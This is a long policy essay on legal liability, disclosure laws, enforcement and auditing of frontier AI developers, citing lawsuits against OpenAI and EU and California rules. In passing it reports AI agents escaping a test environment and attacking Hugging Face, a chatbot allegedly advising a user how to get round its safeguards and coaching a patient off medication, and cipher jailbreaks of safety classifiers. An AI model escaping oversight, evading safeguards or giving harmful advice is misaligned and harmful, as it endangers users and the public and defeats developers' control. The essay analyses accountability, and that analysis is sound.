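Causation can be hard to prove even when everyone knows which chatbot was involved. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions, and the two estates sued OpenAI separately. In April 2026 a federal judge let both cases continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge reasoned that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death by encouraging harm to others might be a different question from whether it caused her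 son's by encouraging self-harm. The ruling was procedural and didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable for either death.

Experts in a lawsuit may want to rerun a conversation on the same model, but developers retire models quickly. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, a day after Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, reportedly died. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents allege GPT-4o designed a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medication. Even if OpenAI kept a copy of the model, the family's experts would need permission or a court order to test it.

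### When it pays to take care

Suppose a model causes an average of $100 million of harm a year, and a precaution that costs $10 million a year would halve it. The precaution is worth taking, since it would prevent $50 million of harm a year. A developer that didn't take it would be negligent under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which requires precautions that cost less than the harm they would be expected to prevent.

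The developer's own calculation depends on how often it has to pay. Say there is a 0.5 chance that someone detects the harm, a 0.5 chance that they then attribute it to the developer's model, and a 0.2 chance that they can prove the case:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05

The developer pays for 5% of the harm, which is $5 million a year without the precaution and $2.5 million with it. The precaution costs $10 million and would save the developer only $2.5 million, so the developer doesn't take it.

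If better information raises the chances to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, the developer pays for 32% of the harm. The $10 million precaution now saves it $16 million by cutting its liability from $32 million to $16 million, so the developer takes it.

The developer breaks even when it pays for 20% of the harm. A few other combinations show how hard it is to get there by improving one step alone:

| Detection | Attribution | Proof | Share of harm paid for | Saving from the precaution | Does the developer act? |
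|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5% | $2.5 million | No |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 12.8% | $6.4 million | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% | $6.25 million | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% | $10 million | Indifferent |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 32% | $16 million | Yes |

A law that improves incident reporting but doesn't help victims prove their cases might not change the developer's decision. If the probability of proving a case is 0.2, even perfect detection and attribution only bring the developer to the break-even point.

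These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones for AI. The example assumes that a developer still pays for its share of the remaining harm after taking the precaution. If the precaution instead cleared it of negligence altogether, the developer would save $5 million by taking it in the first case and $32 million in the last, and would make the same decisions. Courts could make up for a low chance of success with punitive damages. If the chance is 5%, they would have to award more than four times the actual harm to make the precaution worthwhile.

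### Published documents as evidence

Test results can help show what a developer knew. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If a developer's system card showed that a model had helped testers plan a shooting, the developer could hardly deny knowing about the general danger. But a plaintiff would need internal records to show that the developer knew about a particular user.

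Other developers' frameworks can show which precautions are normal in the industry. US courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but they don't let an industry set its own standard. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, a court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm partly because its tugs had no working radios to receive forecasts, even though few tug owners supplied radios. Similarly, an AI developer that doesn't test for dangerous medical advice looks careless if its four competitors do, but a court can still find that all five should have tested even if none did.

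The Wan family's lawyers use OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave, to argue that a precaution was feasible. The Spec treats the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a rule that users can't override, but gives less authority to its guidance against giving regulated medical advice. The complaint therefore says that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". However, writing a firmer rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI hasn't yet answered the claim in court.

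Breaking a published commitment may also be deceptive under consumer protection law. However, private plaintiffs often have to show that they relied on the commitment or lost money because of it. Few customers have read a safety framework, and someone harmed, such as a hospital patient, may not be a customer.

SB 53 does little to help hold developers responsible for harm, because it gives injured people no right to sue a developer for breaking the law's disclosure duties. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) says that liability provisions were traded away after industry lobbying. Victims can still sue for negligence or a defective product under ordinary law. California courts can also presume negligence when someone breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. But SB 53 is about catastrophes, so a person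 with a smaller injury would struggle to use that rule.

Public documents may help most at the start of a case. US federal courts dismiss claims that don't include enough facts to be plausible. Plaintiffs who get past that stage can generally obtain the developer's internal records through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Survivors, families, the province and the local school district are suing OpenAI in California. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the province's lawsuit followed 37 others in the US over the shooting.

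The public record so far contains a mixture of admissions, allegations and one important ruling on secrecy:

- OpenAI acknowledges that it closed Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violent content and didn't tell the police. It says the conversations fell short of its threshold for a credible and imminent risk. It also acknowledges that she later used a second account.
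- British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's reviewers considered her a credible risk and recommended a referral to the authorities, but that the company's leadership declined.
- On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed. She hasn't ruled on whether OpenAI was negligent or whether ChatGPT contributed to the killings.

Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that fuller versions of the complaints must enter the public record on 8 December. The parties can remove one person's name and operational advice about explosives and other weapons. An attachment with the complete logs will take longer because the parties have three weeks to propose redactions.

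As of 5 December, the public knows about the conversations mainly through journalists. In September the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. That coverage also helped the case for openness. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes Corley calling a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" when many of the conversations were already public.

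No frontier AI law would have made OpenAI publish these logs. The death toll was far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, and a system card describes a model rather than a company's decision about one account. Even a regulator with the power to demand documents has had trouble getting them. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI in September to hand over information about the case, and that OpenAI has asked a court to review the order.

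British Columbia also draws on OpenAI's own published documents. OpenAI has said that it didn't contact the police partly out of respect for the shooter's privacy. The province replies that the company's privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. This weakens the privacy defence, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI had a duty to report the shooter, because the policy permits such reports without requiring them.

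The complete logs could show what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar and how obvious the danger was. But the plaintiffs may need to prove that warning the police eight months before the shooting would have changed the outcome, and the logs can't show what the police would have done.

A copyright case better shows what courts can obtain from inside a company. In September 2026 a court unsealed internal documents in a lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In one memo, a Microsoft director called the use of copyrighted work "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". When an OpenAI employee described a way around the newspaper's paywall, the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied "ah nice", according to Yeni Şafak's *Microsoft staff warned of 'astonishing theft' in OpenAI training*.

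Microsoft says the memos expressed personal views, and the court hasn't decided whether the companies broke the law. Still, a plaintiff needs evidence like employees' private doubts to show what a company knew, and no transparency report would include them.

### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), addresses the problem of proof. It applies to products that companies place on the EU market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It explicitly counts software as a product. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

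Suppose Heron, the invented developer, releases a new model in Europe in January 2027. A man in Munich follows its advice to stop taking his medication and has a serious seizure. His case could go like this:

1. He shows the court his conversation with the model and his medical records, which make his claim plausible.
2. At his request, the court orders Heron to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of medical advice. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also make Heron present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
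3. If Heron doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the model is defective.
4. If the model is defective and a seizure is the kind of harm that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

Heron can rebut both presumptions. But if the man still faces excessive difficulty in proving his case after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, he only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it. In the earlier calculation, these rules mainly raise the chance of proof, by weakening a developer's position in court if it withholds information.

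Under the Directive, a developer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is objective, so one developer's published account of a flaw could prevent its competitors from using this defence.

Courts also presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules meant to protect against the risk that injured the claimant. A developer that ignored its duty under the AI Act to reduce systemic risks might face this presumption, but one that failed to publish a training-data summary almost certainly wouldn't, because the summary isn't meant to prevent injuries.

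The Directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the destruction or corruption of non-professional data. A patient whose records were stolen would therefore have a claim only if the theft led to one of these harms. Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so a European province or school district in British Columbia's position would need another legal route. GPT-6 Astra was on sale before December, so claims about it will probably fall under the older rules unless a later update counts as a new product.

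The European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, it was meant to set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims over AI. These rules could have helped people whose claims don't involve a defective product, such as someone harmed by an organization's careless use of AI. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so such claims still depend on national law.

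### Does candour invite lawsuits?

The same calculation shows how much the legal risk of publishing test results could cost a developer. Suppose that one developer publishes its results and another keeps them secret, and that both skip the precaution, with detection and attribution at 0.8 for both. If publication raises the chance of proof from 0.2 to 0.5, the developer that publishes expects to pay $32 million a year and the other $12.8 million. Publishing therefore adds $19.2 million a year to a developer's expected payments, although the two models are equally dangerous.

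Bommasani and colleagues expect careful companies to gain an advantage in court, which would offset some of the disadvantage of disclosure. A mandate would also reduce that disadvantage by making secretive developers publish too, and Europe's presumption of defect penalizes secretive developers once a case reaches court.

Legislators could also keep some disclosures from being used as proof of negligence. US federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident this way, since owners might otherwise leave hazards in place. A similar rule for voluntary reports of near misses seems sensible. Extending it to all test results would go too far, because test results are often the best evidence that a developer knew about a danger and released the model anyway.

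Developers can also use published documents to defend themselves. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI replied that his "misuse" of the product caused or contributed to his death, and noted that its terms prohibit users from seeking advice about self-harm. A company could similarly argue that its system card warned of a flaw, or that it followed its own framework.

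A developer's argument that a user broke its rules deserves limited weight when the developer can foresee that people will ignore them. The Product Liability Directive takes a reasonable approach. A developer can't use its contract terms to limit what it owes an injured person, but a court can reduce the award if that person was also at fault.

### Seeing a system and having power over it

The most far-reaching objection comes from Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), an influential critique of transparency as a way to hold algorithms accountable. Ananny and Crawford question the assumption that people who can see inside a system can understand and govern it. They argue that exposure achieves little when the people exposed have no reason to fear shame or punishment. Disclosure can also shift responsibility onto the public by leaving individuals to find, interpret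 and act on the information. Shen and colleagues cite this work in their criticism of AI data disclosure.

Ananny and Crawford also doubt that looking inside an algorithm is enough to understand its effects, because a system includes the people and institutions around it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, for example, examining the model's weights wouldn't show whether reviewers recommended calling the police, who overruled them or why the second account went unnoticed.

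Their point about power is especially relevant where no law has been broken. If the Florida court agrees that OpenAI had no duty to warn, the plaintiff won't win damages for a failure to warn, even with a complete set of chat logs. Likewise, a patient could obtain every test result for the model an attacker used and still lose her case if the law didn't require the developer to protect her.

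## Who checks that disclosures are made and are true?

Researchers, customers, investors and courts can rely on a developer's disclosures only if the developer makes them and tells the truth. A disclosure law can fail in three ways, and each calls for a different check:

- The company publishes nothing. To catch this, a regulator needs a list of the companies that the law covers and somebody to look at their websites.
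- The company publishes something empty. Catching this takes a standard for how much detail is enough, and a regulator with the power to reject a document that falls short.
- The company publishes something false. Somebody has to compare the document with test records, staff accounts or the model itself, most of which the company controls.

Any reader can see that the training-data statements OpenAI and Anthropic posted under AB 2013 don't name any datasets, but a false statement is much harder to catch because it can look just like a true one.

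### Food labels

Nutrition labels are a common model for AI disclosure, but US authorities have done little to check them. Shen and colleagues, drawing on work by the law professor Lisa Heinzerling, report that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of products in 1994. It found that 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for labels, still stopped random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims.

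The 48% figure doesn't show how large the errors were. It also doesn't show whether they were intentional, since vitamins break down in storage. Labels have still changed what people eat, so a disclosure can be useful even if nobody checks it properly, but a customer who needs a particular number to be right has little protection.

Federal law lets competitors, but not consumers, sue over a false label. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola for allegedly misleading customers about how much pomegranate was in a drink, while federal regulators were investigating POM's own health claims. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead in 2014, but a jury sided with Coca-Cola two years later. Shen and colleagues nevertheless call the suit successful. AI developers could check each other this way, since they have the expertise and a motive. However, they can't see each other's internal records,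 and a company with weak disclosures of its own may not want to challenge a competitor.

Frontier AI should be easier to police than food in one respect, because there are so few large developers that one official could read every framework. But outsiders can't buy an unreleased model or measure its training data the way a laboratory can buy a carton of juice and measure its vitamin C.

Shen and colleagues divide the problem of checking training data into precision and recall. Precision means that the developer used the data it listed, and recall means that it listed everything it used. If a developer names five datasets, an outsider with enough access might confirm that the model trained on all five, but to prove it trained on a sixth, she would need to know what to look for. Querying the model also won't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data or what the workers who labelled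 it earned.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that even a missing document can be hard to interpret. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. They must get an independent audit of the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

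The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't count, or might be ignoring the law.

The city did little to resolve it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. That isn't surprising, because an applicant who gets no notice doesn't know she has anything to complain about. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases.

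California's SB 53 allows the same ambiguity. A developer works out for itself whether a training run passes 10^26 operations, and the state keeps no public list of the companies covered. New York's frontier law is better designed in this respect because once a large developer has registered, anyone can see that it should have a framework on its website. A company could still wrongly fail to register, but a regulator can more easily find a handful of companies with huge computing budgets than thousands of employers that use hiring software.

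### The first year of SB 53

Private parties can't sue over SB 53's disclosure duties, so enforcement depends on California's attorney general. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

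The penalties are also low. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was going through the legislature. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to run a test, publishing a bad result would cost it $12 million. Suppose the developer has run the test and is thinking of lying about the result. If it is caught, and the state treats the lie as one violation, it pays at most $1 million. Neither that penalty nor the original $10 million would deter it, even if it were certain to be caught.

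For Heron, the invented developer with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine of $60 million would make the lie unprofitable if the chance of being caught were above:

$12 million ÷ $60 million = 20%

Lawsuits and a damaged reputation would add to the deterrent effect of the legal penalty in either place, but all three depend on somebody discovering the violation.

The most detailed public allegation of a breach concerns OpenAI's framework. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework when SB 53 took effect, and in May 2026 it added a second, the Frontier Governance Framework. Under the new framework, OpenAI is to assess every new model in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The model gets a risk tier from one to three in each category, and the tier determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply.

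In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing the risk assessments it had promised, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, the group says the tiers are missing for all three major releases since May: the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, also wrote the critique of Anthropic's training-data disclosure.

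OpenAI says it complies with the law. It assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. It says the newer document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. The Midas Project replies that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI seems to have either broken its own framework by not assigning the tiers, or assigned them and left the summaries that SB 53 requires out of its system cards. Its best defence is that its Preparedness tests serve the same purpose under another name. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where OpenAI publicly rated Astra "critical", but much less so for loss of control, the risk that the attack on Hugging Face made urgent.

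The dispute is a modest success for mandated frameworks because Johnston's group could find the gap by comparing public documents. But the group can't tell whether OpenAI's staff assigned the tiers and left them out or never assigned them. If a court found one violation for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI in November, partly over statements that the state considers false. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI actually ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and it broke its internal policies.

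The state's two claims rest on its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. These laws give the state a practical advantage because SB 53 bans false statements on only a narrow set of subjects and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

According to IBTimes UK, the state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint names two OpenAI entities, so if the court treated each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI has admitted as one violation by both, the total would be:

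80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than half the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The state could argue that there were many more violations, for example by counting one for each person who received a misleading statement. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models, which would matter far more to the company than the penalties.

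The case also shows how hard it is to check a company's account, even with legal powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. In CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, a spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information. The complaint alleges that by mid-November OpenAI had supplied only public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office still doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

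OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has worked constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. No court has decided who is right. But a state that has to sue to get information is poorly placed to check routine reports from several companies.

Bonta's office also asked anyone with information about such incidents to come forward, and says it is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). So far, the visible enforcement has followed a public disaster rather than a routine check, much as Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted.

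### Requests for information in Europe

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer of a foundation model for documents and further information without waiting for an accident. It can fine a developer that ignores the request or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If a developer has signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, officials can also compare its public statements with the fuller reports it sends them.

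The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties only since August 2026, so there is little experience to judge by. The Act doesn't require it to announce a request for information, and outsiders may not learn of one unless the case ends in a fine or someone leaks it. Europe's checks may be stronger than California's, but they are also harder for the public to assess.

Shen and colleagues suggest three requirements for enforcing a disclosure law: one agency with clear responsibility, enough resources for that agency, and penalties in proportion to the violation. The AI Act largely meets the first and third for foundation models. SB 53 makes the attorney general responsible, but its penalties are small for the companies it covers. AB 2013 does worst, because it doesn't name an enforcement agency and the likely penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is at most $2,500 per violation.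 A full disclosure could expose a developer to copyright or privacy claims worth far more, so violating AB 2013 might be cheaper than complying.

### What an audit adds

Auditors can check claims that can't be verified from public documents. A system card might report that a model failed 95% of attempts at a dangerous task, but it may omit the exact test conditions or the fact that an earlier version of the test produced worse results. Some details should stay secret because they would help attackers or competitors, and readers without technical training might not understand even a complete record. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes that independent experts examine the confidential evidence and publish conclusions that others can use.

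Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company rather than one model at a time. A thorough check of Astra alone, for example, would have missed the internal research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Auditors would look at internal use, security and how managers make safety decisions, as well as misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would need access to model internals, training processes and governance records, and they would interview staff.

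The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Imagine that Heron leaves out of its system card a test in which its model gave useful help with a biological weapon. The levels might make the following difference:

| Level | How far the auditor relies on the company | Chance of finding Heron's omission | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavily; the auditor mainly assesses a particular system | The auditor might discover the danger in its own tests, but would rely on Heron's account of earlier ones | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
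| 2 | Less; the auditor sees more non-public information and looks at the company as a whole | Good, if Heron's records and staff are honest | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Less again; the auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted | Better, even if some of the records are misleading | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Very little; the auditor can rule out serious deception | Close to certain, even if Heron hid records or supplied a safer model for testing | Not yet feasible |

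No audit available today could rule out a determined fraud. That is a serious limitation, but most bad disclosures probably don't involve elaborate deception. A level 2 audit would have a good chance of catching more ordinary problems, such as a test that staff skipped or a result that someone chose not to report.

Audits also go out of date. A developer can change its model or safeguards within days, and an old certificate might then reassure people about a system that no longer exists. The proposal would have auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings would lapse automatically when those assumptions stopped being true. It would combine periodic in-depth reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after a major release or incident.

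### Illinois, California and the industry's own plan

From 2028, an Illinois audit could catch Heron's omission if Heron's framework promised the test, but probably not if the framework promised very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors also compare a company's practices with those of the rest of the industry, so a weak framework would count against the company.

In 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as a state-recognized auditing framework that includes independent verification organizations, and says that Connecticut and Virginia already have similar laws. Recognition helps customers and insurers tell serious auditors from consultants who favor the developer, but unlike the Illinois law, it doesn't on its own require frontier developers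 to hire an auditor. Another new California law, SB 1119, goes further by requiring operators of companion chatbots to get independent child safety audits and allowing children to sue if a violation causes them actual harm.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up their own standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The standards could be technically strong, because the companies' engineers know what a good test looks like. But the companies would be writing the standards for themselves, and auditors could be no stricter than those standards allow.

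*Frontier AI Auditing* instead recommends a nonprofit that oversees the auditors, sets standards subject to government approval and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal follows the example of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company.

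### Who pays, and who may speak

An auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to please that developer. Illinois's limits on financial ties and fees rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the auditor will still want the developer to hire it again next year.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked strongly affects whether they report truthfully. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment. Factories in Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met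 the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their emissions.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging a frontier model. Even so, a similar fund would be easy to set up for AI. Each large developer could pay a levy, and a public body could use the money to assign auditors.

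Contracts can also stop evaluators from disclosing facts the public needs to know. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. A month later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch revealed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark only after that announcement.

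OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known OpenAI was involved. Epoch said its contract had kept it from disclosing the arrangement sooner, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to do so. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this agreement. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, but OpenAI's announced result was for a different version that used more computing power. The set of problems had also changed. But readers in December 2024 had no way to weigh these possibilities. With one sentence about the funding, they would have known to treat the score as a company's own claim rather than an independent result.

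*Frontier AI Auditing* would require disclosure of financial relationships. It would also standardize contracts so that a company couldn't shop for the auditor with the softest terms. The company could correct factual errors but not control the conclusions. The public might see only a redacted report, but it should always learn who paid for the audit, what the auditor couldn't examine and whether the company removed anything.

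### A small pool of experts

Few people can assess a frontier model, and many of them have worked with or for the companies they would audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the product-testing company UL Solutions. The first three organizations now have evaluation agreements with OpenAI, and some of the four would gain business if governments adopted the paper's proposal. The proposal may still be right, but these interests are a reason to look for support from people who wouldn't profit from it.

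People who work on AI oversight can quickly move into government or AI companies. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing SB 53, one writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, has moved to OpenAI. The report, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

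*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods between jobs in industry and auditing. These would reduce conflicts of interest, but they would also shrink the pool of available auditors. Illinois's start date of 2028 leaves some time to train new ones. But the White House gave frontier developers until the end of 2026 to hire auditors, so developers will probably turn to the few groups that already know them well, or to large consultancies that know more about auditing than about AI.

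## What does disclosure cost, and what should stay confidential?

A developer can let an auditor read things it shouldn't publish, such as the details of an unfixed security flaw. Disclosure can also help competitors and take up staff time, and in the United States a disclosure law may violate a company's right to free speech. Companies have a reason to exaggerate all of these drawbacks, but some are real.

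### Security

Suppose Heron, the hypothetical developer, learns that its model will explain how to break into hospital networks if the user writes the request in a simple cipher. If Heron publishes the cipher, thousands of people could use it the same day. If it publishes only that the safeguards failed in 12 of 40 tests, an attacker learns that the model is worth attacking but not how to get past the safeguards.

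Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between alignment practices and safeguards in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Alignment practices shape how a model behaves, for example by training it on written principles, and describing them usually won't reveal a specific weakness. Safeguards catch violations by users or the model itself, and a detailed description of one might show how to get past it. Charnock and colleagues worry that misaligned models, as well as human attackers, could use this information. This concern is reasonable because models train on web pages, and a public account of how a company monitors its models could end up in the next model's training data.

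But keeping a flaw secret doesn't fix it. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States used ciphers and other methods to get around Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Both exercises worked because the outside testers could see details that weren't public.

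Delaying publication works well when the danger is temporary. A 90-day delay might give Heron time to block the cipher, and other developers could then learn from its mistake. A delay doesn't help with instructions for making a pathogen, which would be just as dangerous ten years later. It also does little for a flaw in an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using the unrepaired copy.

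Telling only the government lets officials act on a warning without alerting attackers. However, an office that held details of every developer's unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for spies. The public also couldn't tell whether officials had acted on the warning.

Redaction keeps most of a document public, but readers can't tell whether the missing words were dangerous or merely embarrassing. In its system card, Heron might honestly redact a testing method but still report that the model gave useful help in 12 of 40 attempts when testers used it. To protect itself, Heron could also redact the 12 and give security as the reason.

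California's SB 53 requires developers to explain their redactions and keep the originals, but no official has to compare the two versions. A better rule would normally let developers redact methods but not results, and would have an independent reviewer check both versions. The reviewer would need the right to say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, as METR can under its agreement with Anthropic.

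### Trade secrets

California law defines a trade secret partly as information that is valuable because others don't know it, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A company therefore has a weak claim to secrecy if its rivals already have the information or would have no use for it.

Rivals can already test a released model, and they know that developers train on huge collections of web pages. A report on how Heron tests for biological dangers might help rivals run better tests, but it would do little to help them win Heron's customers.

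Other facts would be more useful to them. They include the exact mixture of training data, the methods for filtering it and the names of suppliers with exclusive contracts. Charnock and colleagues add the division of computing power between projects, and the existence of a new training run long before the model's release. They suggest that developers delay some of this information, or give summaries that show how fast capabilities are growing without revealing exact resources. (News that a rival has moved computing power into internal research could also intensify a race.)

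Some of a company's losses from disclosure are gains for someone else. If a developer admits to training on copyrighted work, the owners could argue in court that it was "on notice" that it was using their property, according to a legal guide on Mondaq. This is a cost to the developer, but helping an owner discover a valid claim isn't a loss to society in the way that destroying the value of a useful invention would be.

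The claim that the industry could become much more transparent at little cost is partly an assumption. Bommasani and colleagues even expect greater transparency to advance competition, presumably because customers could compare products more easily. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published their training-data summaries under California's AB 2013 without apparent difficulty. But both summaries were vague, so they don't show that detailed disclosure would be as easy.

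OpenAI's European summary is slightly better evidence, since it gave more detail and OpenAI still sells its models in Europe. IBM disclosed far more than either, but it wasn't competing to build the most capable model. The claim that disclosure costs little is more convincing for safety tests than for training data, because companies already write up many of their tests and rivals gain less from reading those write-ups.

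### Paperwork and size thresholds

Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal models to come at the start, when a company has to list its models and set up a procedure. Later reports should be fairly cheap for a developer that already writes system cards and sends California confidential summaries, because it can reuse the material. This sounds right, but it is a prediction, since they say their analysis doesn't cover staff time or other resources.

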